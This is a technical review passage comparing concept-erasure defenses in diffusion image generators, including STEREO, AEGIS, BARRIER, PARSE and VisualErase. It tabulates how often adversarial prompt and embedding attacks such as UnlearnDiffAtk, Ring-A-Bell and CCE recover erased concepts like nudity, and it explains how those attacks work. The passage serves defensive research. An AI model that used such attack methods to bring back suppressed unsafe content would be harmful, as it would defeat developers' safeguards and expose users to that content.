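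Going from one anchor to 200 cut CCE's successes from 39 prompts to 4, but improved FID by only 1.6 points. The large effect on robustness is surprising because Karthik Nandakumar, the senior researcher on STEREO, calls the anchor concept the most critical element for maintaining utility in MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* (2025). With a single anchor, every training step pulls the model towards the same scene, so it may learn a narrow substitution that a new embedding can avoid.

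FID is not a reliable measure of small amounts of damage here. With no searched embeddings, the edited model had a lower (better) FID than the original, although its CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 30.04. Nandakumar gives the example of a model that still draws temples after churches are erased, but draws different temples than before, a change FID does not detect.

### STEREO's results and its closeness to CCE

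| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | CCE, nudity | FID, nudity | CLIP score, nudity | CCE, Van Gogh | CCE, tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 14.13 | 31.33 | 68.0% | 97.2% |
| ESD | 43.2% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 14.49 | 31.32 | 28.0% | 98.8% |
| RACE | 30.7% | 11.6% | 83.2% | 20.28 | 28.57 | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| RECE | 53.1% | 9.5% | 46.3% | 14.90 | 30.94 | 55.2% | 93.6% |
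| AdvUnlearn | 3.4% | 0% | 66.3% | 15.84 | 29.27 | 51.8% | 91.0% |
| STEREO | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.70 | 30.23 | 17.0% | 9.8% |

Under the two prompt attacks, STEREO and AdvUnlearn are too close to rank. Under CCE, STEREO is much more robust than AdvUnlearn for every concept. It also reduces image quality less than AdvUnlearn when erasing nudity, but more when erasing Van Gogh (FID 16.19 against 14.45) and tench (16.49 against 14.70).

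AdvUnlearn's 3.4% is far below the 21.13% in its own paper, partly because Srivatsan and colleagues used different prompts and counted only four exposed body parts. For Van Gogh and tench, each CCE rate comes from 500 images made with one learned vector, so it depends heavily on the outcome of a single search. This may be why CCE succeeded more often against RACE than against the unedited model. The STEREO paper also reports identical FIDs for ESD and UCE on all three concepts, which suggests a copying error.

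On the full I2P set, NudeNet detected 9 exposed body parts in STEREO's images, compared with 743 in the unedited model's. Harmless parts also became rarer, with exposed bellies falling from 170 to 3 and feet from 63 to 0. STEREO may therefore suppress uncovered bodies of any kind, or people altogether. Subtracting "nude figure" from "a nude figure in a field" could easily remove the person along with the nudity.

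STEREO leads on an attack that is almost the same as the one it trains against. CCE, as *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies it to ESD, is ordinary textual inversion on the erased model. STEREO's search minimises the same loss over the same kind of variable, one token embedding fitted to pictures of the concept. CCE is therefore not an unseen attack for STEREO, although it is closer to one for RACE and RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk is only partly unseen, because it also minimises this loss, as *SuMa* points out, and differs in how it arrives at real tokens. Ring-A-Bell is the remaining unseen attack, and AdvUnlearn does as well as STEREO on it.

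The CCE result still has some value because Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing, and the test ran a new search on the finished model, whereas STEREO's own searches ran only on intermediate models that it discarded. The new search seldom found a new vector that worked, so erasing two embeddings evidently blocked many others that textual inversion might have reached. An attack with a different loss, or one that learns several vectors, might do better, and later papers have tried other attacks. *SuMa* also finds that STEREO withstands CCE but reduces image quality.

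### AEGIS's motivating experiment

*AEGIS* starts with the surrogate. It compares the original model's noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" at the highest noise level. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, and the other three were far from them. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions shifted strongly for those two words and only slightly for the others. *AEGIS* concludes that pushing away from one word removes only part of the concept. Five words at one noise level are weak evidence for this, and "impure" is not a close synonym for nudity.

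A second experiment is more informative. The team replaced ESD's fixed surrogate with an optimised one, with and without an inner attack, and tested each model with UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity:

| | Fixed surrogate | Optimised surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, no inner attack | 76.05% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn on the denoiser | 64.79% | 5.63% |

Changing the surrogate helped far more than adding the inner attack, and the combination worked best.

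### How AEGIS chooses the surrogate

AEGIS keeps the form of ESD's surrogate but pushes away from a learned prompt $c'$ instead of the concept's name:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

The learned prompt is the concept's name with one adjustable token in front. The search adjusts this token to minimise

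$$\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the concept's name, $\theta^*$ the original model and $\theta$ the edited one. In each of 1,000 training steps, AEGIS updates $c'$ once, updates an AdvUnlearn-style attacked prompt once, and trains the model to give the surrogate's output on the attacked prompt.

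The paper describes the aim in conflicting ways. Its abstract says that the search moves $c'$ towards the semantic centre of the concept, while an appendix says that $c'$ is deliberately far from that centre. The formula refers to neither. Write $x$ for the original model's prediction at $c'$, and $p$ and $e$ for the edited and original models' predictions at the concept's name. Then

$$\|x-p\|^2+\|x-e\|^2=2\left\|x-\tfrac{p+e}{2}\right\|^2+\tfrac12\|p-e\|^2,$$

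so the best $c'$ gives a prediction halfway between the two models. No other word for the concept enters the calculation. At the start of training the models agree, and the concept's own name is already the best answer.

The halfway point does not explain the gain in robustness either. Let $u$ be the original prediction for an empty prompt. With $\eta=1$, ESD trains $p$ towards $u-(e-u)$. If AEGIS's search always reached the halfway point, $p$ would settle at $u-\tfrac13(e-u)$, only a third as far from $u$. The benefit must therefore come from how the real search misses the halfway point. Perhaps the changing surrogate spreads the erasure over more of the concept, as STEREO's varied anchors seem to do.

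### Protecting other concepts without a retain set

AEGIS uses no retain prompts. Its second loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$, which penalises distance from the original weights. The gradient of this loss is $g_r=\theta-\theta^*$, and $g_e$ is the gradient of the erasure loss. When the two conflict, meaning $\langle g_e,g_r\rangle<0$, AEGIS uses

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,\qquad 0\le\omega\le1,$$

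and otherwise it uses $g_e$ unchanged. A conflict means that the erasure step would carry the weights further from the original. The correction removes a share $\omega$ of this outward movement and leaves the sideways movement alone. The step still reduces the erasure loss, to first order, unless the two gradients are exactly opposed and $\omega=1$.

AEGIS starts with $\omega=0$ and changes it in steps of 0.1, and is meant to raise it as conflicts appear. The printed rule seems to do the opposite, because it moves $\omega$ in the direction that lowers the erasure loss. Lowering $\omega$ weakens the correction, which nearly always reduces that loss, so a continuing conflict would drive $\omega$ back to zero. The code may use a different sign.

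The ablations on nudity separate the two parts of the method:

| Version | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 |
| Fixed surrogate | 52.11% | 17.54 |
| Retain set instead of weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 |
| Weight penalty without projection | 26.24% | 19.84 |
| $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 |

Robustness comes mainly from the surrogate. The plain weight penalty was worse on both measures, which fits RACE's results with a similar penalty. An ordinary retain set did nearly as well as the projection, so the projection's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing retain prompts.

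### AEGIS's results

| Concept | Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| Nudity | AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 62% | 36% | 42% | 18.71 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh | STEREO | 48% | 30% | 24% | 20.42 | 0.281 |
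| Van Gogh | AEGIS | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| Church | ESD | 70% | 60% | 58% | 20.95 | 0.300 |
| Church | STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% | 20.57 | 0.284 |
| Church | AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 0.305 |

AEGIS has the best results throughout this table, and training takes about two hours, twice as long as ESD. Its lead over STEREO on nudity is clear under P4D but could be due to chance under UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO's 30% on Van Gogh conflicts with the 0% that Srivatsan and colleagues report for the same attack. Chance cannot explain the difference between 15 successes in 50 and none, so the two laboratories must have trained or attacked the model differently.

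The comparison with AdvUnlearn is less fair because *AEGIS* combines results from two versions of that method. It lists the 64.79% attack success rate on nudity from the version that trains the denoiser, but the FID from the version that trains the text encoder. Compared with the text-encoder version's published attack success rates under UnlearnDiffAtk, AEGIS is better on nudity (8.45% against 21.13%), level on churches (6%), and nominally worse on Van Gogh (12% against 2%).

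The method also transfers imperfectly. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 26.76% of nudity prompts. The team suggests this is because the newer model's concepts are harder to separate. The paper reports no embedding attack on either model.

### Narrow search or bad surrogate?

*STEREO* attributes earlier failures to searches that miss "blind spots" in the embedding space, while *AEGIS* attributes them to the surrogate. Their ablations suggest that the answer depends partly on the attack. Against Ring-A-Bell, STEREO's loss with no searched embeddings cut the attack success rate from ESD's 35.79% to 4.21%, and adding two embeddings made no reliable difference. In AEGIS's test with UnlearnDiffAtk, the optimised surrogate alone did much better than the inner attack alone. Against CCE, the search was necessary but not sufficient. STEREO's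 loss without it still failed on 46.31% of prompts, but even with the same two embeddings, CCE succeeded on 41.05% with one anchor and 86.31% with Concept Ablation's loss.

S-GRACE is a counterexample to this pattern. Yin and colleagues added a similarity term that changed only the search, but without it S-GRACE was about as vulnerable to UnlearnDiffAtk as ESD. A poor search can therefore ruin robustness to prompt attacks too.

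The effects of the search and the surrogate are also hard to separate in STEREO, because each embedding the search finds changes both the training inputs and the direction that the surrogate subtracts. Using the embeddings only as inputs, with the surrogate fixed, would isolate the effect of the search. For AEGIS, running CCE on the four models in its motivating experiment would show whether a better surrogate also helps against embedding attacks.

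Other methods limit the damage by choosing a surrogate close to the target. S-GRACE picks one automatically, and *SuMa* maps a whole subspace representing the target onto a neighbouring one, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. *SuMa* reports robustness comparable to STEREO's, so a nearby surrogate does not necessarily weaken the erasure. Concept Ablation's loss may have failed because it redirected the two found embeddings one at a time and left the region around them intact.

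## Can an erased model be robust with no attack in its training?

AdvUnlearn, RACE, STEREO and AEGIS all search for inputs that still produce the concept and train on what they find. Some researchers think this is the wrong starting point, because a search finds only some of these inputs and an attacker can find others as long as the denoiser can still draw the concept. In their view, a developer who removed that ability, or shut off the internal features that carry the concept, would not have to guess which attack comes next.

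Earlier results give this view some support. HiRM has no inner attack, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on only about a fifth of nudity prompts. In the AEGIS experiments, an optimised surrogate cut the attack's success rate against ESD from 76% to 26% without any inner attack.

### Pruning the weights that carry the concept

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) gave an early form of the view in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, where they suspected that ESD leaves a concept "hidden rather than forgotten". They compared activations in the original and ESD models and, in each layer, picked the five channels whose activations ESD had reduced most, which they call concept neurons. Prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk changed the activations of these neurons more than those of other neurons, and in the examples they reactivated them. A later workshop version of the paper describes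 ESD's effect as "incomplete and temporary blocking". The evidence is partly circular, since a prompt that undoes ESD's effect on the picture should also undo its effect on the neurons it changed most.

Setting the most affected neurons to zero raised FID from 14.32 to 17.31, probably because they also help to draw other things. Yang and colleagues therefore prune single weights. Each original weight $\theta^*_i$ gets a trainable number $m_i$, and during training the model uses

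$$\theta^*_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m_i}}.$$

The method trains only the factors $m_i$ with ESD's loss, for 250 steps. It then deletes every weight whose factor has fallen to 0.5 or below and returns the rest to their original values. To erase nudity, it deletes 0.0012% of the weights, or roughly 10,000.

Pruning may make erasure more robust because it can only remove connections, whereas fine-tuning can also add a correction that cancels the concept for the training prompt but not for others. This is more likely than Yang and colleagues' explanation, that a deleted weight passes nothing on, whatever the prompt, because every model's weights are fixed after training and the output of the remaining weights still depends on the prompt.

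On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 14% of prompts and P4D on 18%, compared with 60% and 61% for ESD. FID improved slightly, to 13.60. On objects, the gain mostly disappeared. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 36% for churches, compared with 42% for ESD, and 14% for garbage trucks, compared with 10% for ESD. With 50 images per object, these are differences of three images and two images.

Yang and colleagues ran both attacks on their own pruned models, but their version of UnlearnDiffAtk was probably weak, since other laboratories got success rates of 66% to 80% with the attack against ESD on the same nudity prompts. They did not try an embedding attack or compare their method with any that uses attacks in training.

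### BARRIER: limiting the damage so that erasure can be harsher

In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) argue that erasure methods make cautious updates because they cannot control the side effects. Their method bounds the side effects and then erases aggressively.

They start with the activations that 800 generated pictures of nude people produce at a layer. They subtract the mean $\mu$ and find the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. An activation $x$ then has 64 coordinates $z$ along these directions and a remainder $r$ in all the others. If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its constant term by $\Delta b$, the output changes by

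$$(\Delta W\mu+\Delta b)+\Delta W_f\,z+\Delta W_r\,r,$$

where $\Delta W_f$ and $\Delta W_r$ are the parts of the update that act on $z$ and $r$. BARRIER penalises the first and third terms everywhere. For the middle term it draws a box around the concept, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the nude pictures in each coordinate, and puts a protected box on either side, out to the most extreme values seen.

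A linear function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at corners, which the signs of its coefficients identify. This gives the lowest change $\ell$ and the highest change $u$ in each output over a protected box, so for every $z$ in that box

$$\|\Delta W_f z\|^2\le\|\ell\|^2+\|u\|^2.$$

BARRIER adds the right-hand side of this bound to its training loss. The bound covers a continuous region, while UCE protects only the embeddings on its list.

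The box cannot confine the update to the concept, though, because the middle term is linear and the concept's box surrounds $z=0$. Suppose there is one coordinate, the nude pictures lie between −1 and 1, and the protected region runs from 1 to 3. An update that shifts the output by 0.5 at the edge of the box shifts it by 1.5 at the far end of the protected region. The penalty therefore restrains erasure inside the box too, as Miksa and colleagues acknowledge. In a test on a small image generator, replacing the measured box widths with a single number made no difference. BARRIER seems to work mainly as a penalty on weight changes, shaped by the concept's activations.

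The bound also covers only what the model keeps. Miksa and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about removal, so any robustness has to come from the erasure loss. With that loss, the model is trained on noisy pictures of nude people to predict the same noise for "a photo of a nude person" as for "a photo of a person wearing clothes".

| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | BARRIER | Unedited |
|---|---|---|
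| Ordinary prompts | 3.15% | 74.73% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 37.89% | 90.27% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 16.84% | 90.52% |
| CCE | 13.68% | 94.73% |
| FID | 16.61 | 14.13 |

BARRIER has the worst FID in the comparison, even though it is built around preservation. Miksa and colleagues attribute this to a deliberately aggressive setting and a shift in overall appearance. They attacked the same model they measured FID on, without retuning it. The rates they report for the other methods match those in the STEREO paper, so BARRIER is probably the only model they attacked themselves.

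### Why a prompt attack can beat an embedding attack

BARRIER's results look backwards, because an embedding attack is normally the harder test. But neither attack's search space contains the other's.

CCE's single vector has to produce the concept in every picture. UnlearnDiffAtk starts from a prompt describing a scene in which the unedited model tends to draw nudity, so its added tokens only have to bring the nudity back in that scene. They can also spread the concept over several words. BARRIER edits cross-attention along the main directions of the concept. A single vector for "nudity" would probably lie along those directions, so the edit may block CCE more completely than UnlearnDiffAtk. Miksa and colleagues do not explain the gap, and this account is untested.

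CCE's rate can also vary by chance, because it can depend on a single search. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that CCE produced nudity from the unedited model in only 3.5% of cases, and from the ESD model in 46.5%. It cannot be harder to draw nudity from the unedited model, so the search on that model must have gone badly. CCE did work on the unedited model in BARRIER's comparison, but a second search might still give a different rate on BARRIER. The 37.89% is the better guide to how safe the BARRIER model is.

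### PARSE: no training, but still a search

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* proposes PARSE, which removes directions from the value vectors in cross-attention. The paper attributes earlier failures to lists of related words that people or language models wrote without checking how those words steer the denoiser.

PARSE builds its own list. For each token in CLIP's vocabulary, it runs the denoiser on a prompt such as "a photo of" plus the token and records how the prediction differs from the one for an empty prompt. Tokens that steer the denoiser much as the target does become candidates, and a classifier drops those whose images do not show the target. When the target is "apple", this drops "fruit". The remaining tokens define the directions to erase, and the rest of the vocabulary defines the directions to keep. With $R$ and $E$ as tables of perpendicular unit vectors for the two sets, PARSE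 computes

$$E\leftarrow\mathrm{orth}\big((I-RR^T)E\big),\qquad V\leftarrow(I-EE^T)V,$$

where $\mathrm{orth}$ makes the columns perpendicular and of length one again. The first step removes from $E$ anything it shares with $R$, and the second removes what is left from the value vectors $V$.

Taken literally, the first step would leave nothing to erase. Value vectors are linear functions of 768-dimensional embeddings, so they span at most 768 dimensions, and the roughly 40,000 kept tokens would almost certainly span all of them. So the working code must keep only some of those directions.

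PARSE then attacks the edited model. In up to five rounds, it runs textual inversion for 1,000 steps to find a vector that brings the concept back. It adds that vector's direction to $E$ if enough of it lies outside both sets. The paper calls PARSE training-free because the weights get no gradient steps, but the textual inversion is an inner attack.

| Nudity | CCE | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
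|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.85% | 82.15% | 89.92% | 14.23 |
| PARSE without the search | 24% | 27% | 20% | 14.70 |
| PARSE | 3.41% | 5.41% | 2.70% | 14.24 |

Choosing the directions well stops most attacks, and the search stops most of the rest. The search mattered less for Van Gogh's style, where it lowered CCE's success rate from 10% to 6.02% and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 4.5% to 0%.

Because CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk are white-box attacks, PARSE's own rates must come from new runs. However, CCE is nearly the same search that PARSE runs while editing. The paper's tables also warrant caution because they contain matches that separate experiments would not produce. The competing methods' scores for Van Gogh reappear to the second decimal in a table for Monet, and their scores for garbage trucks reappear for parachutes.

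### VisualErase: changing where the denoising leads

Xiang and colleagues make the opposing case most directly, arguing that most methods break the link between words and a picture but leave the model able to draw the picture. They try to show this with a test called TINA+, which works back from a picture of the concept to a starting point from which the model redraws it with an empty prompt.

VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh, an image editor turned 100 pictures in his style into realistic versions, ten for each. For nudity, it painted clothes onto the people in 109 pictures. Write $z^{\text{src}}$ for the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ for that of the edited one. Training adds noise to the original, $z_t=\alpha_t z^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and asks which noise prediction would make the model recover the edited picture instead. The answer is

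$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second form shows why this can be precise. The target differs from the ordinary noise only where the two pictures differ, and there it moves the image towards the edited version. The model has nothing to unlearn where the pictures agree.

The model has to match this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty one. A third loss keeps its predictions on the edited pictures close to the original model's. For Van Gogh, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time when the model was trained with the picture's prompt alone. Adding the empty prompt lowered this to 0%, and the third loss lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7. TINA+ is close to what VisualErase trains on, since both give the denoiser noisy versions of the concept without text.

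| Concept and detector | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Taylor Swift | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 13.8 |
| Nudity, the team's evaluator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.5 |
| Nudity, NudeNet | 30.5% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 19.5% | 15.5 |

The unedited model's FID was 14.0. The result for nudity depends on the evaluator. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, while the team's evaluator, which combines a vision-language model with NudeNet, flagged none. Xiang and colleagues show examples of flagged images, including blurred patches, male torsos and armour.

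VisualErase's evaluator found 15 of 19 explicit images in a labelled set, with no false positives. If it also misses a fifth of explicit images here, it would miss both of two explicit images only about 4% of the time, so few of the 36 images are likely to be explicit by its definition. That narrow definition excludes bare male chests and anything too blurred to recognise. The evaluator detects nudity in only 35.6% of the unedited model's images from ordinary prompts, while NudeNet detects it in 94.1%. VisualErase's zeros on nudity are therefore not comparable with the rates in other papers. The zero against CCE adds little evidence of robustness, because that search barely worked on the unedited model.

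### How close these methods come to attack-trained ones

Of the four methods, only VisualErase matches attack-trained models on a broad set of tests without a search, most clearly for Van Gogh. For nudity, its UnlearnDiffAtk rate, measured with NudeNet, is close to those the same paper reports for AdvUnlearn (23.2%) and STEREO (25.4%), although their rates are consistent with a set of 142 prompts and its own comes from 118. BARRIER resists CCE better than AdvUnlearn does, but on prompt attacks it is far behind AdvUnlearn and also behind STEREO. PARSE matches STEREO only after its search. Pruning needs to be tested against a stronger attack and an embedding attack before it can be ranked with the others.

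The claim that these methods remove the concept itself is less convincing than the claim that they don't need a search. Pruning leaves more than 99.99% of the weights unchanged. BARRIER and PARSE change only cross-attention, the layers through which text reaches the image, so Xiang and colleagues' objection to earlier methods applies to them too. When Xiang and colleagues restricted their own training to cross-attention keys and values, TINA+ still brought back Van Gogh's style 46% of the time.

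## How much image quality does robustness cost?

Robust erasure usually makes a model worse at generating images of other things, but papers measure this damage too differently for their figures to be compared directly. In one of the few broad comparisons under a single set-up, Yin and colleagues measured FID and CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions for eight methods, including their own S-GRACE.

### Eight methods in one set-up

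In this table, "attack" is the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | Nudity: attack | Nudity: FID / CLIP | Van Gogh: attack | Van Gogh: FID / CLIP | Parachute: attack | Parachute: FID / CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100%† | 14.05† / 31.34† | 100%† | 14.05† / 31.34† | 100%† | 14.05† / 31.34† |
| ESD | 80% | 14.36† / 30.12† | 36% | 14.55† / 30.68† | 60% | 17.79† / 29.80† |
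| RACE | 47% | 16.05† / 29.42† | 4% | 15.15† / 30.73† | 38% | 19.93† / 29.00† |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 15.04† / 29.30† | 2% | 14.06† / 31.07† | 14% | 14.85† / 30.86† |
| RECE | 65.49% | 14.45† / 30.95 | 64%† | 13.82† / 31.36† | 40%† | 14.76† / 31.23† |
| Receler | 42.25%† | 14.10 / 31.02 | 0%† | 15.07† / 30.87† | 36%† | 14.85† / 30.77† |
| CPE | 30.28% | 13.89 / 31.19 | 12%† | 14.15† / 31.34† | not given | not given |
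| STEREO | 30.99%† | 15.70 / 30.23 | 0%† | 16.19 / 30.76 | not given | not given |
| S-GRACE | 12.68%† | 15.01† / 29.44† | 0%† | 13.87† / 31.22† | 0%† | 15.79† / 30.71† |

A dagger marks a figure that Yin and colleagues measured themselves instead of copying from an earlier paper. Parachutes are a safer example than churches or tench because ESD has the same FID (13.22) and CLIP score (30.30) in the tables for churches and tench, probably through a copying error.

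Erasing Van Gogh's style reduces image quality little by these measures. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE stop nearly all attacks and stay within 0.2 points of the unedited model's FID. Erasing nudity does more damage, with AdvUnlearn, RACE and S-GRACE each lowering the CLIP score by about two points. When erasing parachutes, ESD uses no inner attack but raises FID by 3.7 points, more than AdvUnlearn, Receler, RECE or S-GRACE. The damage therefore depends on how a method protects other concepts as well as on whether it trains against attacks.

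Across the eight methods, greater robustness on nudity is only weakly associated with a lower CLIP score. The rank correlation is 0.19, where 1 would mean that the more robust of any two methods always had the lower score. The trade-off is much clearer within a single method, for example, when AdvUnlearn uses a lower retain weight or RACE erases extra synonyms.

Some rows combine figures that may describe different models. RACE's 47% comes from its own paper, but its FID was measured by Yin and colleagues, possibly on a model they had retrained. In STEREO's row, the percentage comes from Yin and colleagues and the FID from STEREO's own paper.

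The comparison also favours S-GRACE because Yin and colleagues probably tuned it on the test prompts. They leave the CCE attack out of their main tables, and it succeeds on 59.86% of prompts against S-GRACE but 5.63% against STEREO. For parachutes, S-GRACE's FID is about a point worse than those of AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler, although they write that S-GRACE erases objects without compromising utility.

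### Why erasing more damages more

Suppose training has made the model give a harmless output $s$ everywhere in a region around the concept's embedding. Let $p$ be the embedding of a harmless neighbour, such as "tow truck" when the target is "garbage truck". The model should still give its old output $o$ there. If $p$ lies a distance $d$ from the edge of the erased region, the output has to change from $s$ to $o$ within that distance, so somewhere in between its rate of change is at least

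$$\frac{\|o-s\|}{d}.$$

A stronger inner attack widens the region and shrinks $d$, so preserving the neighbour's output requires a sharper boundary. A thousand or so small training steps seldom produce one unless a loss term enforces it, so the neighbour's output drifts towards $s$.

RACE's results fit this account. When it erased parachutes, recognition of other objects was 41%, compared with 57% after ESD. Kim and colleagues attribute this loss to the neighbourhood their method targets. The trade-off varied widely between objects. For churches, RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by 30 points and accuracy on other classes by 4. For golf balls, robustness improved by 10 points and accuracy fell by 10.

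Close embeddings cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues took their objects from Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and its fish, chainsaws and French horns look nothing like a parachute. The model uses the same weights to generate all of these objects, so every further update to erase parachutes disturbs the others too.

The size of the weight updates depends partly on the replacement concept. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, measured how closely the cross-attention keys and values for 50 celebrities resemble those for the generic replacement. Cosine similarity averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Mapping a concept to a less similar replacement requires a larger change to the weights, which affects more neighbouring concepts.

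### Robustness alone is easy

Yin and colleagues removed the protective terms from S-GRACE's loss one at a time, with nudity as the target:

| Version | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full S-GRACE | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| Without the surrogate term | 0% | 91.12 | 16.04 |
| Without the anchor term | 0% | 87.27 | 16.70 |

Both reduced versions resist every attack and have lost about half of the unedited model's CLIP score, so their pictures have little to do with the captions. The anchor term holds harmless prompts in place. The surrogate term keeps each attacked prompt close to its old meaning, and its effect is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the concept's vector in the original encoder, $b$ the attacked prompt's vector there, and $x$ the attacked prompt's vector in the trained encoder, all scaled to length one. For each attacked prompt the loss is

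$$(1+a\cdot x)+\alpha\,(1-b\cdot x).$$

If the encoder could move $x$ freely, the minimum would lie in the direction $\alpha b-a$. With $\alpha=0$, this is $-a$, the exact opposite of the concept, which probably corresponds to no ordinary prompt. Forcing vectors there distorts the whole encoder. With the published value of $\alpha=1.2$, $x$ keeps much of the prompt's old meaning and loses some of the concept. But if $a\cdot b$ is above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, the best $x$ still points partly towards the concept. The term that protects image quality therefore leaves the prompts closest to the concept only partly erased.

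### The same method, different scores

AdvUnlearn's FID for nudity is 19.34 in its own paper and 15.04 in Yin and colleagues' paper. RACE's is 25.16 in its own paper and 16.05 in theirs. The papers that introduced STEREO and PARSE add two more sets of figures:

| Paper that introduced | Unedited | ESD | AdvUnlearn | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | not given | 18.88 | not given | 25.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.70 | 18.18 | 19.34 | not given |
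| STEREO | 14.13 | 14.49 | 15.84 | 20.28 |
| PARSE | 14.23 | 14.95 | 15.82 | 20.38 |
| S-GRACE | 14.05 | 14.36 | 15.04 | 16.05 |

One cause is the number of captions, which ranges from 5,000 in the RACE paper to 30,000 in Yin et al. Computing FID requires the covariance matrix of the 2,048 numbers that the Inception network produces for each image, and this matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Estimating them from a few thousand images adds error, which raises the score even for a perfect model.

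The number of captions cannot be the only cause, because *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, which introduced PARSE, also used 5,000 and reports an FID of 14.23 for the unedited model. The choice of reference photographs and how each laboratory resizes them probably matter too. The paper describes its FID as the shift from the unedited model, but by that definition the unedited model would score close to zero.

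Much of this noise affects every model in a paper alike, so subtracting ESD's FID from the same paper removes much of it. The results for AdvUnlearn then agree fairly well, with an FID higher than ESD's by 1.2 points in its own paper, 1.4 in STEREO's, 0.9 in PARSE's and 0.7 in Yin and colleagues'. RACE's FID is higher than ESD's by 6.3, 5.8 and 5.4 points in the first three papers that tested it, but by only 1.7 in Yin and colleagues'. Neither caption count nor reference set explains that gap, so their RACE model was probably less damaged. The PARSE and STEREO results may not be independent, since their FIDs for AdvUnlearn and RACE differ by no more than 0.1.

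The gap between two methods can also differ greatly from one paper to another. In their paper on the text-encoder method HiRM, Lee and colleagues report an FID of 3.91 for ESD and 29.65 for RECE with nudity erased. Yin and colleagues report 14.36 and 14.45 for the same methods. The low score of 3.91 and the lack of a score for the unedited model suggest that Lee and colleagues compared each edited model's images with the original model's.

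That explains ESD's low score but not RECE's high one. RECE's CLIP score, which doesn't depend on reference images, also fell, from 0.315 for the unedited model to 0.277. The likelier reason is that Lee and colleagues trained every baseline to erase nine nudity terms at once, from "naked" to "buttocks". RECE did more damage as the list grew, as expected of a closed-form edit that shifts every embedding overlapping with an erased one.

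### What everyday captions miss

COCO's captions describe ordinary photographs and seldom name a painter or a celebrity, so COCO scores barely reflect damage to painters or celebrities other than the erased one. This may partly explain why erasing Van Gogh's style causes so little measured loss in image quality. Even when captions do mention concepts similar to the target, averaging hides the damage. If 1% of the captions mention such a concept, and the CLIP score of those images drops from 31 to 21, the overall score falls by only 0.1.

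FID can also miss changes to the original model's outputs, as Nandakumar's example of the changed temples showed. It usually compares generated images with real photographs, so images unlike the original model's can score just as well. For the same reason, an edited model can score better than the unedited one, as CPE does on nudity and S-GRACE on Van Gogh.

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painters' styles, each in a separate model, and used classifiers to check whether each model could still draw the other twelve concepts. They also tried to recover the erased concept with textual inversion, the search that CCE uses. Two of their erasure methods are uncommon elsewhere in this literature. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task vector method first trains the model to draw the concept better, then moves the weights in the opposite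 direction.

| Method | Erased concept recovered by textual inversion | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

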